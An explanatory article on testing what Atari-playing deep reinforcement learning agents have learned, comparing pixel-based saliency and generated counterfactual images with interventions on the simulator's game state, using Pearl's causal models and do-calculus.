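# Testing What a Vision-Based Agent Has Learned: Interventions on Game State and on Pixels

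## How does a vision-based agent turn a hidden game state into actions?

A vision-based agent is a program that plays a video game from the images on the screen. The variables that define the game, such as where the ball is and how fast it moves, stay inside the simulator (the program that runs the game), and the agent never receives them. Researchers have trained such agents to play dozens of games as well as a skilled person. One way to find out what an agent has learned is to change the image, or the hidden variables behind it, and record how the agent's choices change.

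Most of these agents come from deep reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for assigning an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation. The learning is "deep" when a neural network with several layers represents the policy or the estimates from which the policy follows. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) made the approach famous by presenting the deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN was trained on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s, using a separate network for each game with the same design and settings. On 29 of the games, it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score.

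### One time step of Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. A wall of bricks spans the upper part of the screen, and each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. At each moment the simulator holds a game state, S, which consists of the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's velocity, the remaining bricks, the score, and the number of lives left. The simulator's rendering function, F, turns this state into an image, X = F(S).

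An Atari image measures 210 by 160 pixels, and the console produces 60 a second. The DQN receives a reduced version. The console could display only a few moving objects at once, so in some games objects flicker, appearing in every other frame. Mnih and colleagues removed the flicker by merging each frame with the one before it. Then they converted the picture to greyscale and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels.

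A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Lawrence University's course page *Learning to play Atari games* gives this as the reason for feeding the network several frames at a time. Two game states that differ only in the ball's velocity produce the same image, so X does not uniquely determine S. The DQN therefore takes as input a frame stack, which is the last four images together, or 28,224 brightness values. This makes the input depend on several recent game states, not just the current one.

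The network passes the stack through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the images and respond to local patterns, and then through a layer of 512 units. The output layer has one unit for each available action, and each unit's value is a score that estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99 in this total, so a point 100 steps ahead adds only about 0.37 to the score.

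The agent then takes the action with the highest score, apart from a small share of random moves (5% in the published evaluations), and repeats it for four frames. Meanwhile the simulator computes the next game state from the old state and the action, and pays out the change in the game's score as the reward. F draws the new state, the new image joins the stack, and the cycle begins again. Three equations cover all of it:

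- X = F(S): the simulator draws the state.
- A = π(the last four images): the policy, π, picks an action.
- S′ = T(S, A): the rules of the game, T, produce the next state.

Training changes only π. After each action, the learning algorithm compares the network's score for that action with the reward that followed plus the discounted best score at the next step, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. Mnih and colleagues ran this for 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play. The algorithm received only the images, the game score, the number of available actions and the number of lives, with no description of game objects such as the ball in Breakout.

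### What a high score leaves open

People who watch the agent play describe the game in words such as "ball", "paddle" or "gap in the wall". Each of these is a semantic concept, a feature of the situation that a person can name. The network has a learned representation, a pattern of activity among its units that carries information about the input. These patterns need not correspond to semantic concepts. When Mnih and colleagues examined the 512-unit layer of a DQN trained on Space Invaders, a shooting game, they found screens that looked quite different but produced similar patterns. The screens had similar expected rewards and differed visibly mainly in the player's defensive bunkers, which matter little near the end of a level. Grouping such screens together is sensible for predicting reward, but few players would have a word for the group.

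An agent can play well without using the concepts that a good human player uses. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by adding a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. The pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. They trained one group of networks to predict the expert's moves from these frames, and a control group from frames in which the hint pixels were random. The hint group could read the answer from the pixels, while the control group had to work it out from the game itself. After three million frames of training, every agent scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. Outsiders couldn't either. Of 31 students who watched a video of one Breakout agent from each group, 48% judged the hint-trained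 agent to have the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control.

The researchers planted that shortcut, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents find shortcuts in an unmodified game. It does show that two agents can both play well, and in similar ways, while relying on entirely different parts of the image.

### The tunnel claim

The most famous claim about what a game-playing agent has learned comes from Mnih and colleagues, who reported that the DQN discovers the best strategy for Breakout, which is to "first dig a tunnel around the side of the wall". Once the ball gets through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks and clears many of them without further help from the paddle. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), a blog post by two of the DQN's creators, calls this one of the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Discover's *Google's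 Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* reports that the agent found it after 600 episodes (complete games).

Some evidence also came from inside the system. The network's estimate of future reward was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 once it had.

As the story spread, it changed from the agent digging a tunnel to agents learning to *aim* at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes this later version as a popular hypothesis. Anyone can check whether the agent digs a tunnel by watching the bricks. To say that the agent aims at the tunnel is to make a causal claim, that the network detects the opening in the wall and the paddle sends the ball there because of it. A policy that sent most balls to the same corner regardless of the bricks would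 dig a tunnel too. The rising estimate doesn't settle whether the agent is aiming, because by the time the ball is about to break through, many bricks have gone and the displayed score is high, and the network could be responding to either.

Greydanus and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how agents "learn and represent tunneling". A year later, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *TOYBOX* that the standard software for Atari research offered no way to test the conjecture.

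### Observing a variable and setting it

More footage of ordinary play would not help much. Suppose an agent has a fixed habit of hitting the ball to the left. The habit opens a hole on the left side of the wall and also sends the next ball to the left. A tally of the games will show that leftward shots go with holes on the left, even though the hole has no influence on the shot. The habit is a confounder, a variable that creates an association between two others by influencing both. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that seems to head for a reward pill but actually uses the colour of the floor, which happens to match the pill's location, to choose its direction.

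The usual tool for separating influence from association is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from its direct causes, plus a term for chance and anything else the model leaves out. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has three variables. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, but she can't tell which days those are. On a day with the deficiency, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine. On any other day, each chance is 10%. The deficiency appears in the equations for both the banana and the migraine, but the banana doesn't appear in the migraine's equation because bananas don't cause her migraines.

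In 100 typical days, Cheryl eats a banana on 18 of the 20 days with the deficiency and on 8 of the other 80, for a total of 26 banana days. She gets a migraine on about 17 of those 26, so the probability of a migraine given that she has eaten a banana, P(migraine | banana), is about 0.65. On days without a banana, it is about 0.12. Someone who only kept records would tell her to give up bananas.

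Suppose instead that a friend hands her a banana every morning and makes sure she eats it. Her potassium level no longer affects whether she eats one. She still has the deficiency on 20 days in 100, and she gets about 18 migraines on those days and 8 on the rest, so the probability of a migraine, written P(migraine | do(banana)), is 0.26. It is also 0.26 if the friend takes all her bananas away, so the confounder accounts for the whole gap between 0.65 and 0.26. The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation as it was. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when we observe that X has a certain value, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when we force X to take that value.

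An intervention concerns what happens if someone sets X. A counterfactual is more specific, because it concerns what would have happened in one particular case, given everything known about how that case turned out. For example, Cheryl ate a banana one Tuesday and had a migraine. Would she have avoided the migraine if she had skipped the banana that day? The procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background factors, replace the equation for the banana, and recompute the outcome. The probability that she would have had the migraine anyway is 1, since something other than the banana caused it that Tuesday. If we instead intervene to take the banana away on a day we know nothing else about, the probability of a migraine is 0.26.

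Counterfactual questions about people are hard to answer because the answers depend on guesses about background factors that nobody can observe. They are much easier to answer for a simulated game. Déletang and colleagues write the loop of agent and environment as a structural causal model in which one random seed supplies all the chance. With the seed fixed, a researcher can rewind to a chosen moment, change one thing and let the game run on from there. For example, the researcher can put a missing brick back and see whether the paddle would still have gone left.

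The claim that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels is a claim about do(tunnel), meaning that if a researcher forces an opening in the wall, independently of the agent's habits, the agent will send the ball there. To test this, the researcher must choose between two ways of making the opening. A pixel intervention overrides X = F(S), giving the network an edited picture while the underlying game stays the same. Saliency maps, the heat maps that researchers commonly use to explain what a network responds to, typically rely on this kind of intervention. A state intervention overrides S by deleting bricks from the game itself and letting F draw the result.

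## What does changing the pixels test?

A pixel intervention measures how sensitive the network's output is to a particular edit of the image. The researcher compares the output on the edited image with the output on the original. To make a saliency map, the researcher repeats this comparison across the whole image and colours each region by how much the output changed.

### Jacobian saliency

The smallest edit is one that nobody actually makes. Jacobian saliency computes, for every pixel, how fast an output of the network would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is a derivative, and the Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to Atari agents whose network makes two separate estimates: the value, V, of the current situation, and the advantage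 of each action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual play. For V, the heat at pixel p is

heat(p) = |∂V / ∂Xₚ|

If the derivative is 2, raising the pixel's brightness by 0.01 would raise V by about 0.02. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage map highlighted pixels only when a car was directly ahead.

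A derivative describes the network's behaviour only very close to the original image. Suppose an output barely changes while the ball fades from full brightness to half, then drops sharply as the ball disappears. The derivative at full brightness is near zero, so the ball looks unimportant on the map.

### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps hard to interpret and suggested a reason: the edit that raises an output fastest may have no physical meaning. They chose a visible edit instead, which was to blur a small patch. Their method makes a blurred copy of the whole frame, B(X), and mixes it into the original through a mask, M, which is 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it:

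X′ = (1 − M) × X + M × B(X)

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The network has one output per action, called a logit, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If u stands for the logits on the original frame and u′ for those on the blurred one, then

saliency = ½ × [(u₁ − u₁′)² + (u₂ − u₂′)² + …]

With the study's settings, blurring a 2×2-pixel ball of brightness 1 on a black background of 0 lowers the ball's brightness to about 0.07. A ball at the centre of the mask takes that value in the edited image. Five pixels from the centre, the mask falls to about 0.61, so a ball there would have a brightness of 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.07, or about 0.43.

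Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 on the original frame, and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 when the blur covers the ball. The differences are 1.0, 0 and −1.2, so the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1.44) = 1.22. The probability of moving left falls from 79% to 49%, although left is still the most likely action. A blur over a far corner of the wall might lower only the logit for left, to 1.9, which gives a saliency of 0.005. The map would therefore show much higher saliency at the ball than in the corner. Greydanus and colleagues placed a blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 blurs for an 80-by-80-pixel frame. They made a second map in the same way from the network's value estimate.

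Squaring removes the direction of the change, so if the blur had moved the logits to 3.0, 0.5 and −2.2, making the agent surer of going left, the saliency would still be 1.22. A blur that raised all three logits by 1 would have a saliency of 1.5 but wouldn't change the policy, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### Object saliency

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that keeps the sign and deals with whole objects. A person first makes a small template picture of each kind of object, and a program slides the templates across the frame to find matches. The program then paints over each object it has found with the background colour and runs the network again. The heat is the change in the Q-value, the usual name for the score that a DQN gives each action:

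w = Q(X, a) − Q(X without the object, a)

For example, in Ms. Pac-Man the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If the Q-value of turning right is 4.0 with a ghost on the screen and 4.6 with the ghost painted over, w is −0.6, and the method classes the ghost as a "bad" object. An object with a positive w is "good".

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could use these maps. Forty participants watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

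### What a hot region shows

Pixel edits work well for testing whether an agent uses a particular part of the screen. In the hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, the hypothesis was that the network used a particular strip of the screen, and blurring that strip tests this directly. The blur maps clearly separated the agents that relied on the hints from the controls in all three games. After seeing the maps, 58% of the students judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, up from 35%. But the case was unusually favourable, because the researchers had planted the hints and so knew the answer. Normally, as *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out, nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to check the heat map against.

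Most hypotheses about these agents concern things in the game, but changing the pixels tests only how the network's output responds to an edited image. Suppose a saliency map of Breakout, made by blurring parts of the image, highlights a gap in the wall. A researcher can conclude that blurring that region of that image changes the output, but not that the network represents a tunnel. The same dark pixels are also a spot near the left edge, a break in a horizontal line and a sign that the game is well advanced. The blur disturbs all of these at once, and a network that responds to any one of them will produce the same highlight. Object saliency has the same problem, since the person who made the template chose the label "ghost" and the network may be responding to a patch of red.

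It also matters whether the map describes the agent's policy or its value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their Breakout agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Their evidence was the value map, in which the far left of the wall became salient and stayed so for about 70 frames. The policy had learned to respond to the ball and paddle. Blurring that part of the wall changed the agent's estimate of future reward, which does not itself move the paddle, so the map is weak evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel.

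Cold regions are also hard to interpret. As the ball approached their Pong agent, the researchers found heat on the agent's paddle and almost none on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. But the method blurs only the newest frame, and this network had a memory, so it could have been using the ball's positions in earlier frames. When the researchers weakened the memory by 1%, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, which is consistent with the network using those earlier positions. However, they warned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

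### Images the game would never draw

The rendering function, F, can produce only a tiny fraction of the images that would fit on the screen, and every training frame came from F. The network accepts any array of numbers, so it still returns an output for an image that F could not produce, but its training gives us no particular reason to expect that output to be sensible. Atrey and colleagues make this objection to the pixel edits behind saliency maps, describing the edits as inconsistent with the process that generates the game's images.

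Greydanus and colleagues objected to earlier methods that covered a patch with a grey square, because the square adds colour and edges of its own, which might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur the patch instead, a gentler change that they interpret as making the policy "less certain about the ball's location". However, Breakout always draws a crisp ball. If the logits change, the saliency would be the same whether the network had lost the ball's position or was reacting to a grey smudge unlike anything in its training.

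Painting over an object can cause the opposite problem by producing an image the agent has already seen in a different situation. Between lives in Breakout, the screen shows no ball until the player serves. If a researcher paints out the ball during play, the network may respond as it does after losing a life, and the change in Q-value will partly reflect that response. If the agent receives a stack of four frames and the researcher edits only the newest, the ball is in flight in three frames and missing from the fourth, a sequence the game would not produce.

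### What researchers claimed from the maps

This matters mainly because researchers don't use saliency maps only to find ideas worth testing. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on Jacobian, perturbation, object or attention saliency. (Attention saliency displays the weights that some networks assign to image regions as part of their normal computation.) In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the hot regions to be the agent's focus. Forty also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

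| Claims | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the survey | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Offering an explanation of behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Backed by further experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For one of the three, the researchers let a Seaquest agent play more games and found that it died mainly from running out of oxygen, as they had suspected. For the other two, they edited the picture again. In one case, they added a pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised, and the agent did not eat the pellet.

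Some of the claims are hard to test because of their wording. In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. Tom Zahavy and colleagues described one diver as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could count against a "misunderstanding". Evidence could disprove a narrower claim, such as that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position. But that claim is about when the agent fires, so a researcher could test it without a saliency map.

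Alex Mott and colleagues made a more testable claim about Space Invaders. They wrote that the agent keeps an invisible "trip-wire" on each side of its ship, and that "if a bullet crosses one of them the agent immediately evades". A researcher could test this by placing bullets just inside and just outside the supposed trip-wires. If the ship dodged both equally often, the claim would be false.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as still a mainly exploratory tool in this field and aims to make them systematic. Better statistics make the maps easier to compare between agents, but each map still depends on the pixel edit used to produce it.

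### Letting a network draw the edit

A second neural network could draw edits that look more realistic than blurs and masks. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest change to an Atari screen that would make the agent choose a different action. They call the result a counterfactual state, although it is an image.

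The system learns from 25 million steps of an agent's play. An encoder compresses each screen to 16 numbers. A discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, which removes from the numbers whatever the agent's choice depends on. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it has to rely on the probabilities for the part of the picture that the numbers no longer encode. Changing the probabilities while keeping the 16 numbers fixed then produces a similar screen with the features that go with another action.

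Simply setting the wanted action to 100% can give poor images, so the system looks for probabilities that the agent might really produce. It compresses the agent's internal activity on the original screen to a point, z₀, and searches for a point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | z))

p(a′ | z) is the probability of the wanted action, a′. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second falls as the wanted action becomes more likely. The generator creates the new screen from the action probabilities at z.

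The generated images looked fairly convincing. Thirty people without expertise in machine learning rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the system 1.93.

In a second study, participants had to identify a flawed agent that the researchers had trained with its own ship hidden from the input. After watching videos of a normal and a flawed agent, 17 of 30 people picked the flawed one. After seeing generated images, 27 did, and 60% could name the flaw, which nobody had managed from the videos. Participants could tell because the ship never moved in the images for the flawed agent.

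Another 30 people saw real frames from the game. For each original screen, the researchers searched the recorded frames where the agent had acted differently and chose the one with the most similar internal activity. The number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be chance. The chosen frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, with aliens added or the whole game restarted, and viewers couldn't tell which difference mattered.

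Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, simplify the process with a technique that can turn pictures of horses into zebras. They group frames by the action the agent chose and train a generator to translate frames from one group to another. Training penalises images that don't look like game frames and images that a companion network assigns to the wrong action. It also requires that translating a frame from "left" to "right" and back recovers the original. In one Pac-Man example, the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill. In the generated image, there is no ghost near that route, and the agent takes it. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent fears the ghost.

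They also fed the generated images back to the agents to see whether they took the intended action. The agents did so in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. The agents had five or six possible actions, so even 46% is well above chance. Still, a viewer who assumes that the agent would take the intended action when shown such an image will often be mistaken.

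In the user study, participants tried to identify the object that mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They scored an average of 0.80 out of 3 without generated images, 1.18 with images from the older method and 1.65 with images from the new one. The images did not help people choose the right agent for a given goal or make them more satisfied with the explanation. Some participants complained of visual artefacts. Researchers have tried counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026).

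### A plausible image without a game state

The generator produces images that resemble the output of F, but it doesn't draw them from a game state. One of the Seaquest images from Olson and colleagues contains two player submarines, although no training frame has more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear. A viewer may notice errors like these, but an image can also look normal even though no combination of positions, timers and lives would produce it.

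Even if some game state matches the image, the image doesn't determine which one, because a single frame doesn't show velocities. The agents take four frames as input, but the generator draws only one. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the agent four copies of that frame, so nothing moved from one frame to the next. In Breakout, the ball would hang in mid-air.

The change a viewer notices may also not be the one that altered the agent's action. For the Pac-Man agent that earned its reward by avoiding ghosts, the newer method changed about 55% of the colour values in an average frame, but the average change was only 0.5% of the brightness range. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that networks can react to differences too faint for a person to see. If a ghost disappears while half the maze changes slightly, the agent's new action could be a response to either change.

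*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how the game changes from one step to the next. A reverse version of the model takes an action the user would have preferred and generates an image of an earlier situation that fits it. That image also comes from a learned approximation of the game.

The simulator can't continue a game from any of these images, because the rules, T, take a game state as input. A researcher can record how the Pac-Man agent first responds to an image with the ghost missing, but can't run the game forward from that image to see whether the agent reaches the pill.

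## What differs when the intervention is on game state?

A state intervention changes the game state S, and the game then produces the image and continues from the changed state. We can compare this with editing pixels by drawing the agent and the game as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly.

### The causal graph

Atrey and colleagues draw a single chain in which the game state determines the pixels through F, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits select an action. The behaviour that people watch is a long run of these actions. In their version for Breakout, they divide the game state into its underlying variables and show the network with two outputs, the action logits and the value estimate.

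This chain covers one moment. Déletang and colleagues repeat it for every time step, which shows how one moment affects the next. For two steps and an agent without memory, the arrows are:

- S₁ → X₁ → A₁
- S₁ → S₂ and A₁ → S₂
- S₂ → X₂ → A₂

The two arrows into S₂ represent the rules of the game, T. No arrow runs from X₁ to S₂, so the image on the screen can affect the next state only through the agent's action. An agent with memory has one more variable at each step. This variable depends on the previous memory and the current image, and it helps determine the action.

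### Four places to intervene

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) treats an intervention as a change to some of a model's equations. In a game, a researcher can make such a change in four places without retraining the agent.

| Intervention | What the researcher replaces | Example in Breakout | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intervention | The value of S at one step | Move the ball 30 pixels to the right | F, T and π |
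| Pixel intervention | The value of X at one step | Blur the ball | S at that step, T and π |
| Renderer change | The function F | Draw the bricks in new colours | S at that step, T and π |
| Dynamics change | The function T | Add gravity, so that the ball's path curves | S at that step, F and π |

Renderer and dynamics changes replace a whole function, so they amount to testing the agent in a different game. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, compares two such settings by adding an arrow pointing to each variable whose mechanism differs between them. New colours add an arrow to X, and a change to gravity adds one to S₂. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. A researcher who trains an agent on an original Atari game and tests it in a rewritten copy makes that assumption about both F and T. The assumption can only be approximately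 true because, as Tosch and colleagues note, the original source code isn't available to copy.

Saliency edits act on the pixels, X. Normally the game state, S, is the only parent of X, meaning the only variable with an arrow into it. Atrey and colleagues describe a saliency edit as adding another parent. A blurred image depends on both S and the blur. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) calls this a soft intervention, in which a variable keeps its original causes and gains a new one. A hard intervention cuts off the original causes. By this definition, blurring a patch is soft, because the rest of the frame still depends on S, while replacing the frame with an unrelated picture is hard.

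Setting the state, written do(S = s′), is a hard intervention on S. Usually s′ is the old state with one or a few variables changed. The pixels gain no new parent, and X = F(S) still holds with the new value of S. Peña, in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, shows that any hard intervention can also be drawn as an added parent with an "idle" setting, in which the variable behaves normally, and an active setting that overrides it, so an added parent does not by itself indicate a pixel edit. The two methods differ in whether the researcher overrides the equation for S or the equation for X.

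### The same image gives the same action

Suppose an agent acts on a single image and has a feed-forward policy, which keeps nothing from earlier steps. Let u be any randomness in its choice of action.

- If the researcher sets the state to s′, the simulator draws F(s′), and the action is π(F(s′), u).
- If the researcher leaves the state alone and replaces the image with F(s′), the action is again π(F(s′), u).

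Therefore:

P(A | do(S = s′)) = P(A | do(X = F(s′)))

The equality depends on the network receiving only the image from the game. If the program also passed the number of lives directly to the network, the state could affect the action other than through the image, and the two sides could differ.

Pearl calls experiments with this structure surrogate experiments. A doctor who wants to know how cholesterol affects the heart may find it easier to control patients' diets than their cholesterol. Diet can stand in for cholesterol if it affects the heart only through cholesterol, and if no unmeasured factor confounds cholesterol with heart disease. For the feed-forward agent, the state corresponds to diet and the image to cholesterol, and both conditions hold by construction.

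An agent with memory also responds identically to the two edits if both are made at the same moment of the same game, with the same memory. But the same image at two different moments can lead to different actions. Déletang and colleagues tested this in a maze where a grass or sand tile near the start indicates which end holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so the cue soon disappears from view. Partway along the corridor, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall. An agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time, so its actions beside a given wall depended on a tile it could no longer see. An agent without memory had been using its position by the wall as a reminder of the cue, so when pushed, it reached the correct end 11% of the time for one cue and less than 1% for the other.

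Because of the one-step equality, a careful pixel edit can sometimes replace a state edit. In their Breakout experiment, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and, in one version, the ball and paddle too. They acknowledge that they could have made each of these changes by editing the image instead, though this might have been more tedious.

At that first moment, the advantage of editing the state is that F can always draw the image and the researcher always knows the state behind it, even if ordinary play would never reach that state.

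Editing the state also gives the researcher a clearer variable to change. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Moving the gap in a picture of a wall means changing the pixels, so neither causes the other. In the simulator, the bricks are separate variables that cause the pixels. But a gap is just missing bricks, so the researcher still has to decide which bricks to delete.

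### What happens at the next step

The two methods separate as soon as the game moves on. Call the agent's first action a, which is the same in both cases. Its second action is then:

- after a state intervention, A₂ = π(F(T(s′, a)))
- after a pixel intervention, A₂ = π(F(T(s, a)))

The game computes what happens next from the edited state, s′, when the intervention is on game state, and from the old state, s, when it is on pixels. Pearl notes that setting a variable can affect only its descendants, the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows in a causal graph. The current state is not a descendant of the current image, so editing the pixels cannot change the ball's current position.

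Here is an example with invented numbers. Positions are in pixels from the left and top of the screen. The ball is at (40, 60) and moves 2 pixels right and 3 down at each step. The paddle's centre is 50 pixels from the left, and the paddle can move 4 pixels per step. The agent moves the paddle towards the ball's horizontal position, so it would normally go left. The researcher then moves the ball to (70, 60), either in the game state or only in the image.

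| | State intervention | Pixel intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ball on the screen, step 1 | (70, 60) | (70, 60) |
| Ball in the simulator, step 1 | (70, 60) | (40, 60) |
| Action at step 1 | Right | Right |
| Paddle, step 2 | 54 | 54 |
| Ball on the screen and in the simulator, step 2 | (72, 63) | (42, 63) |
| Action at step 2 | Right | Left |

The ball reaches the paddle's height, 90, after ten moves. In the state version, it comes down 90 pixels from the left. The paddle has moved right ten times and is also at 90, so the agent returns a ball it would not otherwise have faced. In the pixel version, the agent makes one wrong move, and the paddle is back under the ball two moves later. The ball comes down at 60, as it would have without the edit.

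The researcher could repaint the ball in every frame instead, but would then have to work out by hand where the painted ball should go, how it should bounce and which bricks it should break, all of which T normally computes. The score would still depend on the ball in the simulator. In the example, the agent would follow the painted ball to 90 while the real one fell past at 60, and it would lose a life even though it had responded correctly to the frames it saw.

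Chalupka and colleagues describe a similar situation in a simple model. A hidden variable puts a vertical bar into an image and also makes a certain behaviour more likely. The bar therefore predicts the behaviour well, but painting a bar into the image doesn't affect the behaviour, because it doesn't change the hidden variable. Likewise, in Breakout, the ball's position on the screen predicts where it will land because both depend on the hidden state.

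A pixel edit can therefore show the agent's immediate response, such as which way the paddle moves when the ball appears on the right. The claim that an agent aims at a tunnel or avoids enemies is about its behavior over many frames, so testing it requires the edited situation to continue.

### Changes that do not reach the screen

Some state interventions don't change the image immediately. If the researcher reverses the ball's horizontal velocity in the example, the first image stays the same, so the agent's first action does too, whatever it has learned. That unchanged action therefore can't show whether the agent uses velocity. One step later, the ball is at 38 instead of 42, and the agent can respond to the difference. If the network receives a stack of images, the older ones continue to show the old motion for a few steps.

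An edit to game state can also leave the frame unchanged when objects flicker, as they do in some Atari games. Tosch and colleagues show a frame of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which one enemy is missing because of flicker, so moving it would not change that frame. Preprocessing can hide changes too, since two colours of equal brightness become the same grey. A researcher should therefore compare the network's preprocessed input before and after the edit and, if the two are identical, run the game until they differ.

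Conversely, a variable can appear on the screen but not control what comes next. Tosch and colleagues observed that Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, probably from a lookup table that lists their positions in order. If a researcher moves an enemy without changing its place in the table, the game will put it at the next listed position one step later. The agent receives a single frame with the enemy in the wrong place, much as if someone had edited the picture. To make the move last, the researcher has to change the enemy's place in the table or replace the table with a rule that starts from the enemy's current position. Replacing the table is a dynamics change. Tosch and colleagues tried several such rules, including having enemies choose a random direction at each junction or chase the player when it is in their line of sight.

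### The do-operator and the do-calculus

Atrey and colleagues describe moving the intervention from pixels to state in terms of "the do-calculus formalism". The step actually needs only the do-operator, which defines what it means to set a variable. The do-calculus is a set of three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for a harder problem, which is to work out the effect of an intervention from records of what happened without it. In simplified form, the rules are:

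1. **Drop an observation.** P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)) if z gives no further information about y once x has been set.
2. **Replace an action with an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x), z) if, once x has been set, z and y are associated only through z's effect on y.
3. **Drop an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x)) if setting z has no effect on y once x has been set.

The causal graph determines when each condition holds. Peña gives an example with 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Of those who took it, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. But the drug did better within each gender: 93% against 87% in one group, and 73% against 69% in the other. It looked worse overall because most of the people who took it belonged to the group with the lower recovery rate. If gender is the only confounder, rules 2 and 3 give

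P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, gender) × P(gender)

where the sum runs over the two groups. The result is about 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if nobody does, the reverse of the raw figures. The rules turned a question about an experiment into arithmetic on existing records.

A researcher with a simulator can carry out the intervention and measure its effect. Pearl observes that the effect of an intervention is "readily computed from any fully specified model", and a simulator joined to a trained network is such a model because the code contains every equation. If the network outputs action probabilities, those are the probabilities for the first action after do(S = s′). To estimate the probability of a later event, such as losing a life within 100 steps, the researcher runs the game many times from s′ and counts how often the event occurs. With 1,000 independent runs,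 an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

The rules can derive the one-step equality from earlier:

P(A | do(X = F(s′))) = P(A | do(X = F(s′)), do(S = s′)) = P(A | X = F(s′), do(S = s′)) = P(A | do(S = s′))

Rule 3 allows the first step, because the state has no effect on the action once the image is fixed. Rule 2 allows the second. The last step holds because setting the state to s′ guarantees that the image is F(s′). Substituting into the game's equations gave the same answer in one line.

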